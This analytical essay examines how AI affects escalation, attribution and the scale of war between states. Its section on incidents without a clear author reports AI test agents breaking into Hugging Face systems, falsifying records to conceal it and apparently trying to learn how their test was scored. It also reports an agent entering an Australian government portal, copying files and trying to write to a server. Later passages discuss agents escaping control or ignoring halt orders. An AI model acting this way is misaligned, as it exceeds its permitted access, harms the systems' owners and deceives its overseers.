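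Speed is also dangerous when two armed forces are reacting to each other. Suppose leaders need 24 hours to discover that a crisis began with a mistake. If each side takes six hours to answer the other's last move, the two sides will make four replies in that time. If AI helps them answer every half-hour, they will make 48. If each reply is 10 percent stronger than the last, four replies raise the level of force by 46 percent, but 48 multiply it almost a hundredfold. If each is 10 percent weaker, 48 replies bring it close to zero. Faster decisions therefore magnify whatever tendency the two sides already have to escalate or back down, which makes biased advice more dangerous.

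Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. He warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) He also says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war.

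### Using AI to gain time

The same speed could make a crisis easier to control. Suppose a government has 30 minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and its staff need 25 of them to gather the evidence. That leaves five minutes to question the evidence. If AI gathers it in five minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to look for mistakes and contact the other side. They lose this benefit if they use the time saved to act sooner. Waiting is less risky for a government with a secure second strike, because it could still retaliate after an attack.

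AI could also help catch errors. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second system could have compared the analyst's findings with shipping records and flagged any claim without a source. AI that searches images and signals might detect a rival's troops returning to barracks as well as moving forward. But two systems trained on similar data might make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

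Mediators could use AI to search for compromises or to test how a message might sound to the other side. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, quotes Max Kennedy on the importance of seeing a crisis from the other country's position. His father, Robert Kennedy, drew a similar lesson from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when he advised his brother, President John F. Kennedy. A language model could argue the rival's case to officials who might otherwise hear only from people who share their view.

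These benefits fit Kreps's hope that AI will reduce misunderstanding between states, but there is little evidence for them. Researchers could test them by mixing past false alarms with real warnings and asking teams with and without AI to tell which are which. The teams should face a deadline, because AI that helps unhurried analysts might still mislead hurried ones. If the teams with AI caught more false alarms without missing more real attacks, the case for using AI in warning systems would be much stronger.

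### Incidents without a clear author

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified records to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters account that VOA cites. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

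Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system in June. CCTV News reports that the agent was collecting medical data when it got into a portal belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed the intrusion only during a review in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, almost three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called such incidents unacceptable, and OpenAI apologised.

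Nobody appears to have ordered either break-in, and in both cases the company responsible didn't know for some time that its systems had done it. During that time, the US government could not have given an accurate explanation.

Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese government system instead, investigators in Beijing would have found an intruder from a leading American AI company copying files and trying to alter a server. The US government would have denied ordering the intrusion, but it would have said the same after a deliberate operation. Fearon showed that such a statement is uninformative, because innocent and guilty governments would both make it.

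Opening the company's records would be more convincing. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect an innocent American government to open the records 80 percent of the time and a guilty one only 10 percent of the time. If the United States opens them, the officials should lower their estimate to about 11 percent. But the records might also reveal how the company trains its models, so even an innocent government might refuse. If an innocent government would open them only 20 percent of the time, a refusal should raise the officials' estimate only from 50 to about 53 percent. The records would also be less convincing if AI agents could falsify them.

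Such an intrusion would have been unlikely to lead to war. The United States and China regularly spy on each other's computers, and a stolen health file would probably have led to protests or sanctions. An agent would be far more dangerous if it entered a nuclear command network, or any military network during a crisis over Taiwan. An agent that damaged a Chinese AI laboratory would also be far more dangerous, because Chinese leaders might mistake the damage for the kind of sabotage that MAIM's supporters expect. Governments could exploit this uncertainty by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent.

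### Choosing a response before knowing who did it

Predd and colleagues tested how officials might handle this uncertainty in Robot Insurgency, another of RAND's "Day After" exercises. They ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

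The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war, which would call for a forceful response and preparations to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close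 cooperation.

These invented figures show when it makes sense to wait. They give the total harm to the United States from each response.

| Response | Harm if China is responsible | Harm if China is not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 10 | 60 |
| Cooperate with China | 50 | 10 |
| Strengthen defences and investigate first | 18 | 18 |

Investigating first is the best choice if the probability that China is responsible is between 20 and 84 percent. But delay does more harm if further attacks may be coming. If that raises the harm from investigating first to 35, investigating first is never the best choice, and the United States does better to mobilise once it is more than about 56 percent sure that China is to blame. The players similarly said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

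The players also identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps limit the harm from further attacks, which makes it safer to wait for better evidence.

The exercise is weak evidence of what a president would do, because the players knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. But any government unsure whether a rival or an accident caused a crisis would face the same dilemma, because some of the best responses to one are harmful if the other is the cause.

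### Keeping people in control

In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi extended this principle to other military decisions at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

The newer understanding is broader but vaguer. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of major military operations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi speaking more generally about keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both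 favoured some minimum limits on AI. Asked what those limits were, he said they had not discussed definitions (张, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

A rule that a person must approve any attack would stop a machine from launching one by itself, but it would not have prevented the near miss with the Chinese ship, in which people were about to act on false information. The 2024 statement has the same gap, because a president could make the final decision to use nuclear weapons while relying on AI for the warning, the analysis and the list of options. A more useful rule might require officials to know which parts of a report came from AI, and to have someone check the original evidence before forces move.

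Neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping a promise to leave people in charge. The promise could still help if both governments already want to leave people in charge and each fears only that the other does not.

### A channel for AI incidents

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments had already agreed to hold talks on AI in 2023 and met in Geneva in May 2024.

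The new dialogue has moved quickly by comparison. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led its first round in September. The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen summit, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

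It is less clear whether the incident channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on which incidents to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

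The Australian case shows why the reporting rules matter. If the victim had been China, a direct line to Washington would have been of little use for most of the summer, because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Even after OpenAI found out in August, the US government could have warned Beijing only if the company had promptly told US officials about the incident.

A high threshold for reporting would also have missed this case, since the intrusion hurt nobody. But if governments had to report every unauthorised login, they might overlook the important reports. They could set a low threshold for military and nuclear systems and a higher one for everything else. Triolo adds that whether the channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since a full account of an incident could expose a company's secrets or a weakness in the victim's defences.

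### What Cold War measures achieved

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union developed several such measures after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1963 they opened a hotline, an encrypted telegraph link. In 1972 they agreed on ways to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships, and in 1987 they agreed to set up centres in both capitals to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

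Governments have used these channels during crises. According to the War on the Rocks essay, American leaders sent messages over the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the role of the centres to cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. This record shows that rivals will keep a channel open for decades and use it even when they are accusing each other, though nobody can know whether the hotline prevented a war.

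The essay also describes the limits of such measures. Governments can easily abandon them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Diplomats can become absorbed in negotiating them and lose sight of the practical benefits. The measures are also unlikely to deter a government that wants a war, although a rival that suddenly stops following shared practices may give early warning of its plans.

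In 1967 American leaders could use the hotline to explain where their ships were and what orders they had given. But after an incident involving an AI agent, the government at the other end of the line might not know whether the agent was American, what it had been told to do, or whether it was still active. The two governments could practise for such an incident by staging a harmless intrusion, telling neither crisis team who was behind it, and measuring how long the teams take to find the company responsible and agree on what happened.

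## What decides how destructive a conflict becomes?

A crisis that escalates can end in a skirmish or in a war that kills millions, so making conflict less likely doesn't always reduce the expected damage. If there is a 10 percent chance of a conflict that would do 10 units of damage, the expected damage is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. A measure that cuts the chance to 5 percent but raises the damage to 30 units increases the expected damage by 50 percent, to 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

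A measure that halves the chance of conflict is worthwhile only if it less than doubles the harm a conflict would cause. Threats of massive retaliation could easily fail this test. A measure can also reduce expected damage even though it makes conflict more likely. For example, moving data centres away from towns might make the centres more tempting to bomb. If this raised the chance of an attack from 10 to 15 percent but cut the harm from an attack from 10 units to 4, expected damage would fall from 1.0 to 0.6.

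### A few wars cause most of the deaths

About 129,000 people died in battle in 2024, according to ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service. Russia's invasion of Ukraine killed an estimated 76,000 of them and the war in Gaza 26,000. Two of about 60 conflicts caused almost four-fifths of the deaths.

Over longer periods, the pattern is even more lopsided. Statisticians often describe it with a power law, in which the frequency of wars that kill x people is proportional to x^−α. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts α at about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found similar values in three datasets, one of which includes civil wars and fighting between non-state groups. If α is 1.6, wars that kill at least 100,000 people are about a quarter as common as wars that kill at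 least 10,000.

The table applies this rule to about 1,000 imaginary wars, leaving out any that would kill more than 100 million people.

| Deaths in each war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 749 | 2 million |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 188 | 6 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 47 | 14 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 12 | 36 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 90 million |

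The three largest wars cause about 60 percent of the deaths. Preventing one of them would save, on average, more than ten times as many lives as preventing all of the 749 smallest.

The average size of past wars is a poor guide to the size of future ones. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and found that the average size of a war looks infinite. The true average must be finite, since a war can't kill more people than are alive. But a few decades of data will usually miss the largest wars, which makes the average too low.

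Scholars disagree about whether very large wars have become less likely since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that war has declined. Ohio State University political scientist Bear Braumoeller rejected that view in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. He told the university's Mershon Center that luck could explain any apparent decline, and that the escalation process behind the two world wars still exists. According to a review in Law & Liberty, he thought the long peace since 1945 was only slightly less likely to be due to chance than the world wars were.

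Very large wars are so rare that it is hard to tell a real decline from luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that long quiet periods can occur even if the underlying danger never changes. For example, if great powers went to war at random about once every 50 years, there would be a 20 percent chance of 80 years of peace. If the true rate had fallen to once a century, the chance would be 45 percent. Eighty peaceful years are therefore fairly weak evidence of a decline. The scholar Azar Gat, in a passage cited in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, notes that the nineteenth century also had two long periods of peace among the great powers.

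A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, accepts Braumoeller's finding that the rate at which conflicts begin has not fallen steadily since 1816, but is much more critical of his claim that the distribution of war sizes has stayed the same. Braumoeller found no clear difference between wars of different periods, but with so few large wars to compare, his test could easily have missed a real difference. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and 1994. This is good evidence against his claim, but it is less reassuring about the future, because the change around 1910 was the start of the deadliest period in the record.

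Even if Braumoeller's critics are right, the largest wars deserve the most attention. Halving the number of wars in the table's last row would still leave it with 45 million deaths, more than any other row.

### What makes a war large

*Stakes of survival.* A government that expects defeat to destroy it has much less reason to stop fighting than one in a border war, which can stop when its losses outweigh the value of the land. AI could turn a border war into a war for survival if leaders believed that the winner would also gain lasting dominance through AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war over the island might also decide who can build the most capable AI systems. No current war shows this effect clearly.

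AI could also make it easier to keep fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a RAND assessment that cheaper and more capable uncrewed weapons may favour countries that can mass-produce them. A government that loses drones instead of soldiers may face less pressure at home to make peace.

*Weapons that reach civilians.* The war in Ukraine shows how AI can increase the scale of targeting. Ukrainian operators can choose a target and let a group of drones coordinate the strike themselves. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. If only 1 percent of those were civilians, the system would make about 120 mistakes a week. Better target recognition could spare civilians, but not if armed forces use it mainly to strike more often.

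Mass killing doesn't depend on such technology, however. Deliberate attacks on civilians, which the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts separately from battles, killed around 76,500 people in 2025, the most since 1994 (Gunnarsson, 2026, *UCDP*). The figure for 2024 was 14,200, and PRIO's *Conflict trends* attributes the increase to the conflict in Sudan. Whether armed groups want to kill civilians, and whether anyone stops them, can matter more than how advanced their weapons are. AI would change the scale of killing most by helping people to spread disease or to cut off power and water across a whole country.

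Wars grow when other countries join in. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) warns that governments increasingly support armed groups in other countries, which could lead to more deaths. At least six outside states back one side or the other in Sudan's civil war. For Russia's war in Ukraine, China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

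AI could make outside help in a war cheaper and easier to deny, since a government can share software or intelligence without sending troops. That could draw more governments into wars, although those that have sent no soldiers can also leave more easily. Whether allies join depends heavily on what they have promised. Studies that Kempkey and colleagues cite found that countries honoured 23 to 30 percent of alliance commitments when researchers counted every treaty obligation, but about 75 percent when they counted only specific military promises.

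A war is likely to be more destructive when the enemies have no credible way to end it. They may keep fighting because neither trusts the other to honour a ceasefire, or because they disagree about who is winning. If a war kills 5,000 people a month and has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, on average it will last 20 months and kill 100,000 people. If that chance falls to 2.5 percent, the expected death toll doubles.

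AI could worsen both problems. Realistic fake videos could persuade the public that victory is close or that the enemy has broken a truce. Kempkey and colleagues report that 75 percent of UN peacekeepers say false information affects their safety, though the figure does not measure how much of it comes from AI. An AI agent that kept attacking after its government ordered a halt could also ruin a ceasefire that both sides wanted. But AI could also help observers confirm that troops had withdrawn.

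### How small wars could start large ones

A regional conflict can grow into a large war, as happened in the First World War, so governments can't safely concentrate on relations between great powers and largely ignore smaller conflicts. Kempkey and colleagues therefore question the common assumption that non-great-power conflict is a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than war between great powers. They use the term for civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as the war in Ukraine. They ask whether the total risk from these conflicts could be within a factor of ten of the risk from war between great powers.

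Their Model A follows a single conflict as it escalates. It multiplies four quantities:

rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × share that leaders fail to calm down.

For illustration, suppose there are ten relevant conflicts in a decade. Rival great powers get involved in 30 percent of them, 10 percent of those escalate towards a direct clash, and leaders defuse 95 percent of the escalating crises. The expected number of great-power wars is then 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015 a decade. Now suppose AI made three modest changes, raising involvement to 40 percent and escalation to 15 percent, and leaving leaders able to defuse only 90 percent of crises. The expected number would be 10 × 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.06, four times as many.

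Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute current case. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the Philippines' defence treaty with the United States. They also point to India and Pakistan, which now have ties to opposing great powers.

During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of smaller wars, none of which led to direct war between them. This seems to count against this model, but Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high and leaders contained it. Washington and Moscow could communicate, had hours to make decisions, and did not fully control the groups they supported, so a clash between those groups did not automatically involve their patrons. AI could weaken some of these protections by speeding up decisions and spreading false information.

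Some of their evidence for that high danger is weaker than it looks. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but smaller wars did not necessarily cause them. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power committed itself to defending an ally. The adversary escalated anyway in 41 percent of those cases, but that does not necessarily mean that great powers fought each other.

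Even so, the record doesn't prove that the risk was negligible. If 50 proxy wars had each carried a 2 percent chance of leading to a superpower war, the chance of avoiding one altogether would still have been 36 percent. The count is also zero only if we exclude the Korean War, in which American and Chinese armies fought each other.

Supporting a proxy can also keep a conflict small, because a government that can deny its involvement finds it easier to back down. Russia worked through armed groups in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became far greater after it abandoned that approach and invaded.

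Model B looks at the combined effect of many smaller conflicts on relations between great powers:

instability multiplier × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war.

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller conflicts have no effect. If great powers have two crises a decade and each crisis has a 2 percent chance of becoming a war, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the expected number of wars per decade from 0.04 to 0.06. This increase could happen even if none of the smaller conflicts spread.

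Smaller conflicts could raise the multiplier by changing alliances. Military governments in three countries of the Sahel, just south of the Sahara, expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Armenia began moving from Russia towards the West after Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023. Rivals may be tempted to test a new protector's promises because they are unproven.

Wars also let armed forces test AI in combat. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share lessons from Ukraine, and Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less certain that this makes great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favour defenders could make great powers less likely to attack each other.

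A government could reduce the danger in Model A by managing a particular dispute, such as the one over Second Thomas Shoal, but reducing the danger in Model B would require broader measures, such as arms control or clearer alliance commitments.

### Terrorism and subversion

Kempkey and colleagues also argue that smaller wars increase the harm to expect from catastrophic terrorism. They calculate this harm as

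attempts × chance of success × severity.

If there are ten attempts a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a decade. Doubling the chance of success raises the toll to 4,000. Raising the deaths from each success to a million, with the chance still at 2 percent, raises it to 200,000.

The table gives their judgement of how likely each quantity is to rise as AI advances, but not of how far it would rise.

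| How AI or war could help terrorists | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

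The quantity with the greatest potential to raise the toll, severity, is therefore one whose rise they regard as only a realistic possibility.

People learn skills in war zones that they can't learn from manuals, such as how to use drones when an enemy is jamming them. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn more, but attacks were already increasing before those reports. Human skills have spread in this way, but Kempkey and colleagues have not yet seen advanced AI do so.

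AI could help attackers plan. Like a human expert, it can answer questions and adapt its advice, but using it avoids the risk that an expert will go to the police. Several attackers and plotters used AI in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made them more effective. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. A RAND study in 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve plans for a biological attack. Another RAND study, in December 2025, concluded that newer models could guide users through technical steps in developing such weapons. The two studies used different methods and measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the danger grew. Attackers would still have to obtain materials, make a weapon and release it without getting caught.

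In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries more about the spread of such weapons than about a rival's AI lead, partly because he expects nuclear deterrence to hold. He worries less about governments using biological weapons than about individuals and small groups doing so, because a government has to fear retaliation and infecting its own people. But if everyone on earth could make a deadly and highly infectious disease, he thinks somebody would obviously try. If one person in 100 million tried, that would be about 80 people. If each had a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 55 percent.

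Manufacturing and delivery have been important obstacles for non-state groups. A disease that spreads from person to person would remove much of the delivery obstacle, because infected people would carry it to others. Fearon hopes that AI will be equally good at designing vaccines, and thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists. He also expects them to be harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because the same biological research has enormous medical benefits.

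He pairs this danger with mass subversion, in which governments, groups or individuals use AI to spread distrust. He thinks people would probably split into groups that have incompatible ideas of what is true and trust no outsiders. He doubts that anyone could use AI to make a whole population believe the same thing. Subversion may kill few people directly, but it could make other disasters worse. During an epidemic, for example, people who distrusted their government might refuse a vaccine.

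Fearon based his ranking on judgement rather than calculation. If he is wrong about nuclear deterrence, war between great powers could again be the greater danger, as the distribution of past war deaths suggests.

### Losing control of AI in a smaller war

Kempkey and colleagues' study is most speculative when it discusses AI systems that escape human control. An army that is losing may use a system before engineers have tested it properly. A government short of officers and officials may let AI do their work, with access to secret information or the power to issue orders. If the system then pursued its own goals, investigators might not be able to enter the war zone, prove that AI had caused the harm, or reach the computers to switch them off.

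War could also make commanders more cautious, since an unreliable weapon might get their own soldiers killed. Kempkey and colleagues accept this and don't quantify this part of their argument. The argument also holds only if the armed forces of smaller countries, or armed groups, have AI systems capable enough to be dangerous if they escaped control.

The study identifies five influences that could each affect several dangers at once: the quality of available information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, how widely capabilities spread, and how far governments and armed groups respect existing norms. Improving one of them might therefore do more good than a remedy for a single danger. For example, better ways to identify fake videos could help leaders calm a crisis and help their governments trust each other between crises. But the overlap also creates a risk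 of double counting, since the spread of drone technology appears in both the arms-race and terrorism arguments.

The study's main limitation is that it judges whether smaller conflicts raise each danger but not by how much, which matters a great deal for its central question. If war between great powers has an expected damage of 100 units and smaller conflicts raise its probability by 1 percent, they add 1 unit. If they raise it by 20 percent, they add 20. Only the second increase would, through this route alone, bring the expected damage from smaller conflicts within a factor of ten of that from great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not estimated this ratio. They show that nobody should assume the gap is large, but they do not establish that it is small.

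### Violence within states

Kempkey and colleagues leave out direct deaths from smaller conflicts because other researchers have already measured them, but any estimate of total damage should include them. Organised violence killed about 245,000 people in 2025, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*, and no two great powers fought each other that year. A great-power war that killed 100 million people would have the same expected annual toll if its probability were about a quarter of 1 percent per year. If the probability is 1 percent per year, the expected toll is about four times as high. This comparison counts only deaths, so it gives no extra weight to a war that might destroy civilisation.

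Most conflicts take place within one country. UCDP recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. Eight were between states, and WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* reports that the other 57 were between governments and rebels.

AI could change these wars by giving rebels cheap drones and governments better surveillance. The spread of drones has not yet caused an overall rise in deaths from fighting between non-state groups such as cartels. That fighting killed about 14,500 people in 2025, the fewest since 2013. Drones may have made some groups more dangerous, but other factors evidently affected the death toll more.

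AI might also help a small group seize power. Fearon cites a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about coups by heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects. Plotters normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or give the plot away. AI workers and armed robots that were secretly loyal to one person would remove much of that protection. Nobody has yet observed a coup of this kind.

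A coup of this kind might kill few people on the day, but it could do harm later through repression, or through civil war if part of the army resisted. It could also make foreign wars more likely. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that dictatorships in which one person holds most of the power are significantly more likely to start military disputes. A foreign government might also attack because it feared what the new ruler would do with the country's AI.

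Some protections against coups could also reduce the risk of war. If several institutions had to approve important military orders and independent experts checked AI systems for hidden loyalties, a single leader would find it harder to seize power or start a war on impulse. These checks would need to keep working in an emergency, when leaders have the strongest excuse for removing them.

### Limiting the harm once fighting has begun

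The goals of preventing war and limiting its harm can conflict, as American planners found with nuclear weapons. In 1957 Henry Kissinger argued that a threat of all-out nuclear war was too dangerous for an enemy to believe. The United States later adopted "flexible response", which gave its leaders smaller nuclear options. The historian Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that academic theorists never accepted Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, but that it became part of NATO's plans.

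Smaller military options could reduce the chance of an all-out war or increase it. If leaders with only large weapons have a 1 percent chance of using them, and 80 percent of such uses lead to all-out war, the chance of all-out war is 0.8 percent. Adding smaller weapons might double the chance of use to 2 percent. If only 30 percent of uses then grew into all-out war, the chance of all-out war would fall to 0.6 percent. If 50 percent did, it would rise to 1 percent. Neither escalation rate has been tested in a real nuclear conflict.

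Enemies can also agree, openly or tacitly, not to attack some targets or use some weapons. Fearon cites research suggesting that mutual deterrence discouraged the use of chemical weapons in the Second World War, even though the countries were fighting for survival. Governments could try to set similar limits on using AI to attack hospitals, water supplies or nuclear command systems. Such limits work best when both sides have something to lose and can tell who broke them, so a channel for reporting AI incidents would be as important during a war as before one.

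To end a war, leaders must be able to stop their own forces. Armed forces could design AI weapons and cyber agents to stop working after a set time unless a commander renewed their orders. A ceasefire would then take effect even among systems that had lost contact with headquarters. But an enemy could try to disable the weapons by jamming the renewals, so commanders might insist on long periods between them.

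The terms of a ceasefire matter too. If one side has to give up its best territory or weapons at once, it has to trust the other completely. The two sides could instead withdraw in small steps and have observers check each one, so that neither would gain much by cheating. As in Fearon's model of gradual concessions, no single step should shift the balance of power too far.

Defences at home can save lives even if diplomacy fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that AI may worsen the consequences by shortening the time available to respond. It recommends stronger cyber defences, public health plans and ways to communicate with the public in a crisis. It also cautions against using preparation for disasters as an excuse for failing to prevent them.

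A simple model of an epidemic shows how much preparation could achieve. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and each infected person passes the disease to 1.5 others. The tenth round of new infections will contain about 5,800 cases. If masks, cleaner indoor air and rapid testing cut the rate of spread to 1.2, the tenth round will contain about 620. If they cut it to 0.9, it will contain only 35, and the outbreak will die out. A slow response also makes the outbreak larger, because at the original rate the number of new cases more than doubles every two rounds.

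These measures would help whether the disease came from a government, a terrorist or a laboratory accident, so officials could start them before knowing who was responsible. They are also less likely to alarm a rival than missile defences or fortified data centres. Vaccine research is more sensitive because work on dangerous diseases can look like preparation to use them as weapons. Governments could reduce suspicion by publishing the purpose of the research and letting foreign scientists visit the laboratories.
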